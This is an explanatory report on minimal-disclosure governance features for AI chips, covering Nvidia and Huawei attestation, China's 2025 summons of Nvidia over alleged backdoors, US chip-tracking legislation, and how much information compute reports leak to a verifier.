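# Minimal-Disclosure Governance Features for AI Chips and China's Sovereignty Concerns

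## How an AI chip can prove facts about itself

A governance feature is a function, built into an AI chip or attached to it, that reports on or limits the chip's use to support a rule or an agreement. Some proposed features would serve export controls. Others would help two states keep an agreement about AI. The host state, where the chips run, would let the chips report on themselves, and the verifier, a foreign state or an international body, would check whether the reports are true. China is a demanding host state, and in 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about whether outsiders could track or shut down the chips it sold there.

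### Why chips are a place to check an agreement

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for neural-network arithmetic, mainly multiplying large matrices. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Huawei's Ascend chips, which the company calls neural processing units, are a Chinese rival. *GuardAIn*, a study by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, observes that accelerators have converged on a design that plugs into a host computer, has its own fast memory and runs many computing units in parallel. Huawei's Ascend 910A has thirty-two cores for neural-network arithmetic. It also has a small general-purpose processor that starts the chip and runs its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Much of a chip's security depends on this processor and its firmware.

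One chip's memory is far too small for a large model. By the same researchers' figures, a model with 70 billion weights (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 147 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory. Training time is an even harder limit. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. A single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, while 100,000 of them at full speed would need about twelve days. Developers therefore join chips into clusters with very fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of the scale at the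 frontier.

This need for hardware attracts people who want to check an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three useful properties of computing power: outsiders can detect large training runs, because they need buildings and a lot of electricity; sellers can withhold chips; and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied freely. Checks can also be limited to a small share of chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

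Existing rules make little use of this. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The American order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, had its own threshold. Both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and Ansari finds no independent technical means of checking those figures in either case. Evidence from the chip itself would be more useful to a foreign government, which usually can't send auditors or go to court as a domestic regulator can.

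### One attestation, step by step

That evidence is an attestation, a statement about a chip's identity, software or activity that is signed with a key held inside the hardware. Attestation relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner of the private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this owner signed exactly that message.

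The H100 is a good example because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of its security system from the outside. The following description of an attestation draws on that paper, with some details from Nvidia's documentation.

1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns an identity key into tiny fuses on the chip. Every chip gets a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor on the chip has access to it. Nvidia also vouches for the chip with a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine device. A chain of such certificates leads up to Nvidia's own root key.
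2. At start-up, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the main firmware and launches it only if the signature is valid (secure boot). It also measures the code, which means that it computes hashes of it and keeps them. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives a concrete case for BlueField-3, a networking processor: one 384-bit hash covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable code, and another covers the firmware that runs afterwards.
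3. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. Without it, an operator could record a good answer, alter the software and replay the recording for years.
4. The chip puts the nonce *n* and its measurements *m* into a report and signs the two together, with an attestation key *k* that derives from the identities in the silicon. The verifier receives *n*, *m* and the signature Sign<sub>*k*</sub>(*n*, *m*).
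5. The verifier checks that the certificates lead up to Nvidia's root key, that the signature fits the report, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements equal the reference values for approved firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists results for the nonce and for the measurements separately, each as a plain pass or fail.

If everything passes, the verifier knows that a genuine chip of this make is running this version of its software, but not how much work the chip has done. To show that, the approved software would have to include a trustworthy counter and put the count in the signed report. The counter would also need protection because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a cryptographic module can work perfectly and still produce a worthless result if someone has corrupted its inputs.

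Many commercial customers leave the fifth step to the manufacturer. Nvidia runs a cloud service that compares a GPU's evidence with the reference values and returns a signed verdict. According to its privacy notice, the company collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity in the process. Intel also offers a verification service, but it forwards the evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia and issues no verdict if Nvidia's service is down. A bank renting chips may not mind this arrangement, but under an agreement between states it would involve an American company in every check on a Chinese data centre. A verifier could instead run the comparison on its own machines, though the certificates and reference values would still come from Nvidia.

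### What Nvidia and Huawei chips can already do

An attestation describes only the software running at the moment of the check, so it is useless if the operator can swap that software a minute later. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, are meant to prevent this. An enclave is an isolated part of a processor that runs code and holds data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Chipmakers developed enclaves for accelerators so that customers could rent computers without exposing their data or model weights to the cloud company. In an agreement, the same isolation would protect the verifier's measuring code from the data centre's operators.

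Nvidia introduced enclaves on its GPUs with the generation that includes the H100. The GPU works with an enclave on the main processor, made by Intel or AMD, and encrypts the data that travel between them. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their platform did not support an enclave across several. In April 2026 Ansari still called this the central limitation, since frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of newer Blackwell GPUs that also encrypts the links between them. This is still far from protecting a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, though Nvidia also documents attestation for some of the switches and network cards such a cluster would need.

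*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found many of the necessary functions already present on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. The report warned that commercial versions are not generally designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close the gap. Nvidia's security model for the H100 does not cover attacks in which someone opens the package and probes the connections inside. Gu and colleagues regard such attacks as difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a state with good laboratories and thousands of chips could sacrifice many of them in the attempt.

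For Ascend, most of the public evidence comes from Huawei. Huawei (2025) says in a security white paper that Ascend chips have a built-in hardware root of trust (the fixed key and first code on which all later checks depend), secure boot, remote attestation and an enclave. The chip generates a measurement report of its identity and security status. As described, these are the same functions that Nvidia offers. The white paper includes the usual notice that a customer's purchase may not cover some of the features described, so it does not establish which Ascend chips in use have these features or have them enabled.

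*GuardAIn*, a study by Dhar and colleagues, gives more detail about one older chip, the Ascend 910A. They write that the vendor programs a key into fuses during manufacture, that nobody can extract this key, and that the control processor checks at start-up that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The researchers built a prototype enclave by modifying the firmware, without changing the hardware or using an enclave on the host computer. It slowed text generation by 0.91% on a small language model and training by 0.16% on another. (An earlier version of the work, *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), appeared a year before the white paper.) The result suggests that attestation on Chinese accelerators would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. It provides little evidence about resistance to a determined owner, because the design assumes that the chip itself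 is trustworthy and excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as power use or timing.

### Reporting, fixed limits and remote control

Engineers can use attestation to build quite different features. For a host state, the most important difference is whether a feature only reports on the chip, restricts it in a way fixed at the factory, or leaves someone abroad in control of it.

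A reporting feature sends out a statement that may reveal a great deal, but it cannot stop the chip or interfere with its work. The statement might concern training compute, location, or cluster size, meaning the number of chips joined by links fast enough to train one model together. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a location scheme in which servers in known places send the chip a signal and use the delay to calculate how far away it can be at most.

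Limits fixed at manufacture work without the chip sending any messages. One proposal that Ansari reviews would give each chip fast links only to a fixed group of other chips and keep its traffic with all others below one gigabyte a second, so that nobody could assemble a very large cluster. No chip on the market has such a limit yet. The host state would disclose nothing while the chips ran, so the verifier would need another way to confirm that the limit was present and that nobody had removed it.

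Remote control lets someone outside the host state stop or slow a chip after the sale, through a signal, an update or a permission that runs out. "Offline licensing", another scheme in the CNAS paper, needs no live connection but still counts as remote control, because a foreign issuer decides whether to renew the licence. The chip uses up its licence as it computes, then slows down or stops. In a version from the research organisation RAND, an expired licence leaves the chip with 1% of its performance. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it would give whoever controls it leverage that many states will not accept.

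A feature can change from one kind to another, depending on who can update it. In the CNAS version of the limit on fast links, the exporter can update the settings, which turns a fixed limit into remote control. Reporting features have a milder form of this weakness. An H100 accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so whoever holds the signing key decides what future reporting code may do. The host state could decline to install an update, but CNAS has also outlined a security module that would block any chip without current firmware. With that module, even a chip with modest reporting features would depend on foreign permission to run.

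### Each side has to trust the maker

The host state worries that the device sends more than the parties agreed or has capabilities that the documented design does not show. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a deliberate backdoor that gave American agencies access to voice messages. Public criticism kept it from catching on. The documentation of current accelerators does little to ease this worry. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the H100's security processors work from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, and they found that an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents assign attestation to different processors. The discrepancy did not matter for their purposes because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary, but to a government that does not trust what is inside that boundary, it suggests that the documentation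 can rule out very little. Several researchers have proposed open-source designs for this reason.

An operator could try to deceive the verifier with a false report. If he extracted the key from one chip, he could imitate that chip in software and sign any report he liked. He could also tamper with the counter that supplies the data for the report. Defences against both attacks are at various stages of development, and all of them rely on the manufacturer not helping the operator.

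On Chinese-made chips, this assumption is the weak point. The root key at the top of an Ascend chip's certificates belongs to Huawei. If its government ordered it to, Huawei could generate a key on an ordinary computer and certify it as the key of a genuine chip. That computer could then sign a report containing the verifier's fresh nonce, the hashes of the approved firmware and any figure for training compute, and the report would pass all the checks in the fifth step. A valid signature only shows that the signer had a key certified by the maker, and here the maker answers to the party under inspection. An American verifier would not have this problem with Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, but China would have to trust an American company about what else the chips can do.

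## What China objects to in chip governance features

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator asked for evidence about what else Nvidia's chips can do. The summons is the closest thing to an official Chinese position on governance features, though it concerned a product on sale rather than an agreement between states.

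### The summons and Nvidia's reply

In a short public statement, the CAC claimed that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), which carries a report from the state news agency Xinhua, calls this "relevant proof materials". Neither version specifies which documents or tests would be enough.

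The CAC offered no proof of its own, such as a test result, a faulty component or an incident. Its statement also didn't name the American experts, as Tang (2025) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Nvidia may well have mature technology for locating or disabling chips, but it doesn't follow that the company put it into the H20.

The CAC did not have to prove anything to summon Nvidia. It invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each of which lets officials summon a company once they see a significant risk. According to Geopolitechs, a summons is not normally a penalty, and the fines Nvidia might face under these laws were at most 500,000 yuan, a tiny amount for a company of its size. The more serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023,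 less than two months after the CAC opened it. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Chinese officials had not mentioned a review of Nvidia when they issued the summons.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. It then published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that a Chinese version followed on 6 August. Nvidia argued that a hardware kill switch would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It distinguished hardware controls from software such as a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner can choose to use. The company was happy to offer monitoring software "with the user's knowledge and consent". The post contains no design files or results from outside testers, so readers cannot use it to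 verify Nvidia's claims.

### What other Chinese bodies have said

Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had published a general warning on WeChat. According to a translation by Geopolitechs, the ministry said some foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors built in during design or manufacturing. Makers could use these to turn on cameras and microphones remotely, or to collect chosen data in the background and send it back. The ministry advised people in sensitive positions to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

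State media were more aggressive. A WeChat account belonging to the commentary section of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a post entitled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?". It mainly demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The research group China Media Project found that the post never appeared in the newspaper itself, though news organisations around the world reported that it had. The young editor who signed it did not use the title reserved for commentaries that express the leadership's consensus. China Media Project considers the post an attack meant to spread online, and official only in a looser sense.

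Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave more technical detail a few days later. ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* summarises its article, which described possible backdoors in hardware and software. The hardware examples included changes to the firmware that starts the chip, and shutdown thresholds tied to physical conditions. The software concern was updates to CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that many developers depend on. These examples describe what someone could do to a chip, and none is a finding about the H20.

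In 2026 Chinese officials made a different case, with complaints that would apply equally to a chip with no reporting feature. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's July response to three American export-control bills, one of which would require location checks on chips. The spokesman complained of damage to supply chains and the politicisation of trade, but did not mention tracking or backdoors. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced chips abroad, requiring licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. China's foreign ministry condemned the rule as economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for applying American law abroad (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry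 threatened countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

### The American proposals behind the suspicion

The CAC could point to actual American plans. A week before the summons, the White House had asked government departments, in its AI Action Plan, to explore location verification on advanced AI hardware to ensure that the chips were not in "countries of concern", of which China is the most important. Such a feature is meant to find chips that are in China against American wishes, and no assurance about data protection could make that purpose attractive to the Chinese government.

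The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 by Senator Tom Cotton and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the original draft would have required advanced AI chips, within 180 days, to have a means of verifying their location before export. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study further mechanisms, including tamper protection and throttling (slowing chips down), and could make them mandatory within two years. The draft did not call for kill switches, and it prohibited features that would disable a chip without due process. Because that process would be American, the prohibition would reassure an American cloud company more than a Chinese one.

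The location requirement allows more than one method. Infobae, an Argentine news site citing Foster's interview with *MIT Technology Review*, lists inspections of data centres, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. The Act would show where a chip is but would not give anyone the means to switch it off. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly meet the requirements but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

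By December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. This was the last approval it needed before a vote on the whole defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes would oblige the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, The Standard reported the same week.

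Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce another bill in 2027 that goes further. It would require operators to have licences for advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Withholding a licence would therefore disable a chip remotely, which is what the CAC claimed to fear in 2025. Foster has only announced the bill so far, but his party takes control of the House in January.

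On 30 November 2026, Nvidia also announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控*, stresses that Fleet Intelligence is neither a built-in GPS device nor a remote switch. A small program that customers install on their servers continuously collects basic operating data about the GPUs and the machines around them and sends it to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages.

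The decision weakens Nvidia's 2025 reply, which relied on users being free to choose. Nvidia described the tool as an optional update while developing it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Some customers must now accept it to get chips. Nvidia can fairly answer that the tool is still not a backdoor, because it is documented software with no shutdown function. The requirement should also have little direct effect inside China, where Nvidia's data centre sales were near zero by its own account in August 2026. But a Chinese official can point out that an optional feature became compulsory for part of the market within a year, under pressure from Washington.

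### Which fears are on record

Chinese bodies have voiced some of the fears that Western analysts attribute to them, but not all.

The CAC named location as a concern but described the harm only in general terms, as a threat to the security of users' networks and data. Most obviously, the United States could use location data to find smuggled chips and cut off whoever supplied them. Analysts can also infer a military danger, because a map of a country's AI chips would show an enemy which buildings to attack, but that argument does not appear in any of the Chinese statements above.

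Chinese officials have said they fear data collection, but they have said hardly anything specific about AI workloads. The Ministry of State Security warned that foreign products might send selected data home, and two of the three laws that the CAC invoked protect data. Extending this fear to what an outsider could learn from an AI data centre, such as how large a training run is or when it will finish, is an inference, though a reasonable one. CSIS reports critics' argument that location reveals little about use, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. If so, a verifier who starts with location will soon want to know what the chip is doing as well.

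None of these statements mentions the theft of model weights, but the risk follows from the general idea of a backdoor. A chip holds a model's weights in its memory while the model runs, so a hidden function that could read the memory and send out its contents would expose them. Anyone who received a full copy would have the model without paying to train it. For a leading Chinese developer, this might be worse than having its chips stopped for a few days, and it would be much harder to notice.

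The other function the CAC named is disablement, which a foreign government could use to interrupt a training run or shut down services that depend on AI. Processors ordinarily slow down or stop when they get too hot, so Yuyuan Tantian's shutdown thresholds are not suspicious in themselves. A threshold would become a weapon only if an outsider could change or trigger it, and nobody has publicly shown that anyone can do this to an H20. But the fear also concerns later chips, and for those Foster's announcement is better evidence than anything the CAC published.

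The charge of hidden functions is harder to answer than the others. Nvidia could leave out a location feature and document its absence, but documentation cannot rule out a backdoor, which is undocumented by definition. The CAC also asked about "vulnerabilities", which can be honest mistakes, so even a well-meaning manufacturer could fail to satisfy it. The demand for "convincing security proofs" is therefore important, but it is frustrating because the Chinese bodies have not explained what would convince them. Even a governance feature that reported only one harmless number would leave open whether the rest of the chip had hidden functions or vulnerabilities.

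China's recorded objections to one-sided obligations concern only export rules. Its complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" is that Washington makes rules for others and answers to nobody in return. Applying this complaint to chip features is an inference, but a plausible one, because the Chip Security Act would require tracking of chips sent abroad and nothing comparable for data centres in the United States. China would lose standing as well as information, since it would submit to checks that its rival escapes. An agreement under which American chips reported to China on the same terms would remove this objection but not the fear of backdoors.

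### Whether security is a pretext for domestic chips

Some American commentators suspected from the start that the CAC had reasons other than security, as Raleigh (2025) did in *China's Sudden 'Safety Concern' of Nvidia's Chips* the week after the summons. The obvious candidate is the promotion of Chinese chips, and a good deal of evidence supports it. The Ministry of State Security recommended domestic products in the same notice that warned of foreign backdoors. The Express Tribune reported in *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) that Yuyuan Tantian also complained about matters unrelated to security, saying the H20 was neither advanced nor good for the environment, and ended by saying consumers could choose not to buy it. CSIS notes that Beijing had already used American export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies.

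The timing also fits this explanation. The US government had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales only about two weeks before the summons. Two US cabinet members then publicly played down the chip's quality and argued that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. If China's government wanted Huawei to grow, it now had a reason to discourage purchases whether or not the H20 had a backdoor. Chinese buyers later showed little interest in the more powerful H200 either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not a neutral source, attributed the scarcity of orders in November 2026 to China's efforts to build its own chips.

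Other facts are more consistent with a real fear. In August 2025 Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, and Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work. Spying or a shutdown would do the most damage there, though the point is not decisive because these are also the users a government can most easily instruct. Avoiding the H20 also meant giving up a useful chip. Leading Democratic senators had objected to its sale because it gave China capabilities that Chinese chips could not. The United States was also embedding trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China, according to a Reuters report of 13 August 2025 listed in the Hoover Institution's *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*. Trackers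 in shipments are not evidence of backdoors in the chips, but they make Chinese suspicion of American intentions easier to understand.

China's fear of remote shutdown could be real and also serve as a pretext for promoting its own chipmakers. A government that seriously worries about this will want chips that no foreign supplier can shut down, so it will support its own manufacturers. Either explanation would lead us to expect China to promote Huawei, so the promotion doesn't show which is right. A better test would be to let Chinese experts inspect an American chip as thoroughly as they wished, but no such inspection is on public record. If they were satisfied and the government still discouraged purchases, the pretext explanation would be much stronger.

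The question matters less for an agreement between states than for Nvidia's sales. A reporting feature on a Huawei chip would not take business from any Chinese company, so the commercial motive would largely disappear. The fear of a foreign backdoor would also shrink, though it could return if foreigners had designed the feature. China would still be reluctant to tell a foreign verifier where its chips are and what they are doing, especially if it did not get the same information in return.

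### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communication about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry and the White House described the results in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the ministry wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

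The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on chips in other countries. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he said one of the trip's main achievements was that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions chips only in connection with American export restrictions.

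Chip verification is not among the reported results of either meeting. The two governments have not agreed to limit training compute or cluster size, so there is nothing yet for chip data to verify. Their one substantive commitment, on human involvement in military decisions, concerns commanders and procedures, so counting operations or chips could not confirm it. Before the November meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

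## What a report reveals beyond what it states

A chip that sent only one number every three months would still reveal more than that number. A rival acting as verifier could note when each message arrived, compare it with the previous one, and combine the number with what the rival already knew about the chips. A host state that worries about data collection, as China does, therefore has to judge a reporting feature by everything the verifier could infer from its messages.

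### Measuring leakage

Computer scientists call the study of such inferences quantitative information flow. They treat a system as a function that takes secret data and produces an output others can see. An attacker starts with some beliefs about the secret and revises them after seeing the output. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes leakage as the difference between how valuable the attacker's information about the secret is before and after seeing the output.

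An AI data centre's secret is its private records *x*, such as the number of operations each chip performed in each hour. The report is a function *f*(*x*) of those records, but the verifier also sees when the report arrives, who signed it and what earlier reports contained, so these count as output too. For example, each H100 signs with its own key, so the verifier could count a data centre's chips by counting keys. The delay before a reply also gives a clue to the chip's location.

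When the verifier sees an output *y*, it can rule out all records that would have produced a different output. *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) measures the resulting leakage in bits as −log<sub>2</sub> P(*y*), where P(*y*) is the probability the verifier gave *y* beforehand. An output the verifier was certain to see leaks nothing, and one it gave a 50% chance leaks one bit.

By this measure, a surprising output leaks the most information, even when it leaves the observer less certain than before. Soares and colleagues discuss an attacker who is seven-eighths sure of a secret that has three possible values. The output rules out the value the attacker favoured and leaves the other two equally likely. The attacker has learned three bits but is now more uncertain. A government that had overestimated a rival's computing power would be in the same position after an unexpectedly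 low report. Harack, Trager and colleagues mention this risk in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where they note that verification could expose a state that is bluffing about its power.

Disclosure is minimal if, whenever two sets of records give the same answer to the agreed question, the verifier cannot tell from the messages, including their timing, signatures and history, which set produced them. For example, if the question is whether a total is below a limit, the verifier cannot tell a total far below the limit from one just below it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a possible design in which data centres have no connection to outside networks and only short, verifiable statements of compliance leave them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a similar goal, to show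 that chips are not part of a large training run while revealing as little as possible about their work, and calls methods for this underexplored.

*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) explains that when several parties use a cryptographic protocol to compute a joint result from private data, the protocol hides the data during the computation but can't stop anyone from drawing conclusions from the result. If the parties find those conclusions too revealing, they have to compute something else. According to *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019), the same holds for secret data that the parties feed into secure hardware.

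### One data centre, four reports

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a simple formula for the compute that a customer has used. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed actually achieved, the seconds of activity and the number of chips. Imagine a data centre with 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. From 1 January to 31 March, a period of 90 days, they achieve 40% of their peak on average:

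20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the 10<sup>26</sup> of the revoked American order. Suppose the average comes from a quarter in which usage varied. The chips run miscellaneous jobs at one-sixth of their peak for two weeks, train a large model at half their peak for nine weeks, and then return to miscellaneous jobs. The operator could report this quarter in four ways.

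| Report | Entries in 90 days | What a rival learns about capacity | Start and end of the training run | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold report against 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 | Very little | Nothing | Nothing |
| Quarterly total | 1 | At least 8,000 chips | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weekly totals | 13 | At least 10,000 chips | To within a few days | Large ones |
| Hourly log for each chip | 43.2 million | The exact number of chips | To the hour | Each one |

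At full speed, the chips could perform at most 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the quarter. A rival who already knew the number of chips would learn from the threshold report only that they ran below 64% of their peak on average. If the rival had considered every total up to the maximum equally likely, the report would leak about 0.6 bits of information. In practice it would leak less, because developers seldom reach 64% of peak during a large training run, so the rival would already have expected the answer.

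The quarterly total is more useful to someone who doesn't know the number of chips, who can use it to estimate that number. The reported work would take 8,000 chips even at full speed, and between 16,000 and 27,000 at a more plausible 30 to 50% of peak speed. A rival who has counted the chips from other evidence can work out their average use, which shows how good the operator's engineers are.

Weekly totals reveal the training run because they jump from 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the third week and fall back after the eleventh. The rival can infer that a run began around 15 January, ended around 18 March and used at most 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and can start watching for a new model. If the whole cluster stopped for a day during the run, that week's total would drop by a seventh. The same drop would occur if a seventh of the chips were broken all week, so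 the rival would know that something had gone wrong but not what.

A log for each chip shows which chips start, pause and resume together. Those chips are probably working on the same job, so the log also shows how the operator divides up the cluster, how many spare chips it keeps and how long its engineers need to restart after a crash. With more detailed data, software can recognise the type of work. Ansari cites classifiers that used measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and processor use to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though nobody was trying to disguise the work.

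The evidence supporting a report can reveal more than the report itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies tell the US Commerce Department twice a year how much compute each customer has used. The companies would support each total with billing and utilisation records, which could contain much of what the weekly totals and the log reveal. This may be tolerable for companies that answer to a regulator, although Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as relatively invasive. But a foreign government that received the same records could learn much more from them than from the total.

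### How repeated questions find the hidden number

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but multiple answers can together reveal more. *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014) warns that a result alone can reveal private data, and that the problem grows when parties compute several results from the same data.

In the example, the host first confirms that the total was below 10<sup>26</sup>. Suppose the verifier could then choose new limits, each halfway through the remaining range. The host would have to answer that the total was not below 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but was below 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 6.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It would then answer "not below" for three more limits, at roughly 5.6, 5.9 and 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. After these seven threshold reports, the verifier would know the hidden total to within about 2.5%.

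No government would knowingly agree to such an interrogation, but one could do so by accident. A data centre that runs at a steady pace has a similar total every quarter, so if negotiators keep lowering the limit, each new report narrows the range of possible totals a little. Daily reports on a running total reveal more, because on the day the answer changes from yes to no, the verifier learns the total almost exactly. With a second limit, it could also work out the pace between the two dates.

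The two sides could prevent this by fixing the limits and reporting dates in advance and allowing one answer per period. Each report would have to go out on its agreed date, whether or not the data centre had crossed a limit, so the verifier might learn of a breach almost three months late. If the agreement allowed extra questions, the host could keep count of how much information it had revealed. Soares and colleagues mention monitors that track leakage in real time and can stop a system when it has leaked too much.

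### Fixing a number before anyone sees it

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The host computes a hash of a private number and sends the verifier only the hash. The host can later reveal the number, and the verifier can check that it matches the hash. The host therefore cannot change its numbers after learning which ones the verifier wants to see.

The host has to add a long random string to the number before hashing it. Without it, the verifier could hash every possible value and see which one matched. This would take a fraction of a second in the example, where a weekly total rounded to the nearest 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP has only about 12,000 possible values. Adding a 256-bit random string makes guessing infeasible.

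One short hash can cover a very large set of records. If the host recorded a daily count for each of the 20,000 chips, it would have 1.8 million entries for the quarter. It would hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one hash was left. To reveal an entry later, it would send the entry, its random string and 21 other hashes, which show that the entry belongs to the set. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds. Harack and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the verifier picks a very small fraction of the entries and the host reveals only those.

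Even a small sample may reveal more than a threshold report should. A hundred randomly chosen entries would give the verifier a good estimate of the chips' average use. Multiplying that by the total number of entries would give an estimate of total use, which the report was supposed to hide. The two sides could avoid this by having a machine they both trust check the sample and output only a pass or a fail. A commitment also doesn't ensure that the count is accurate.

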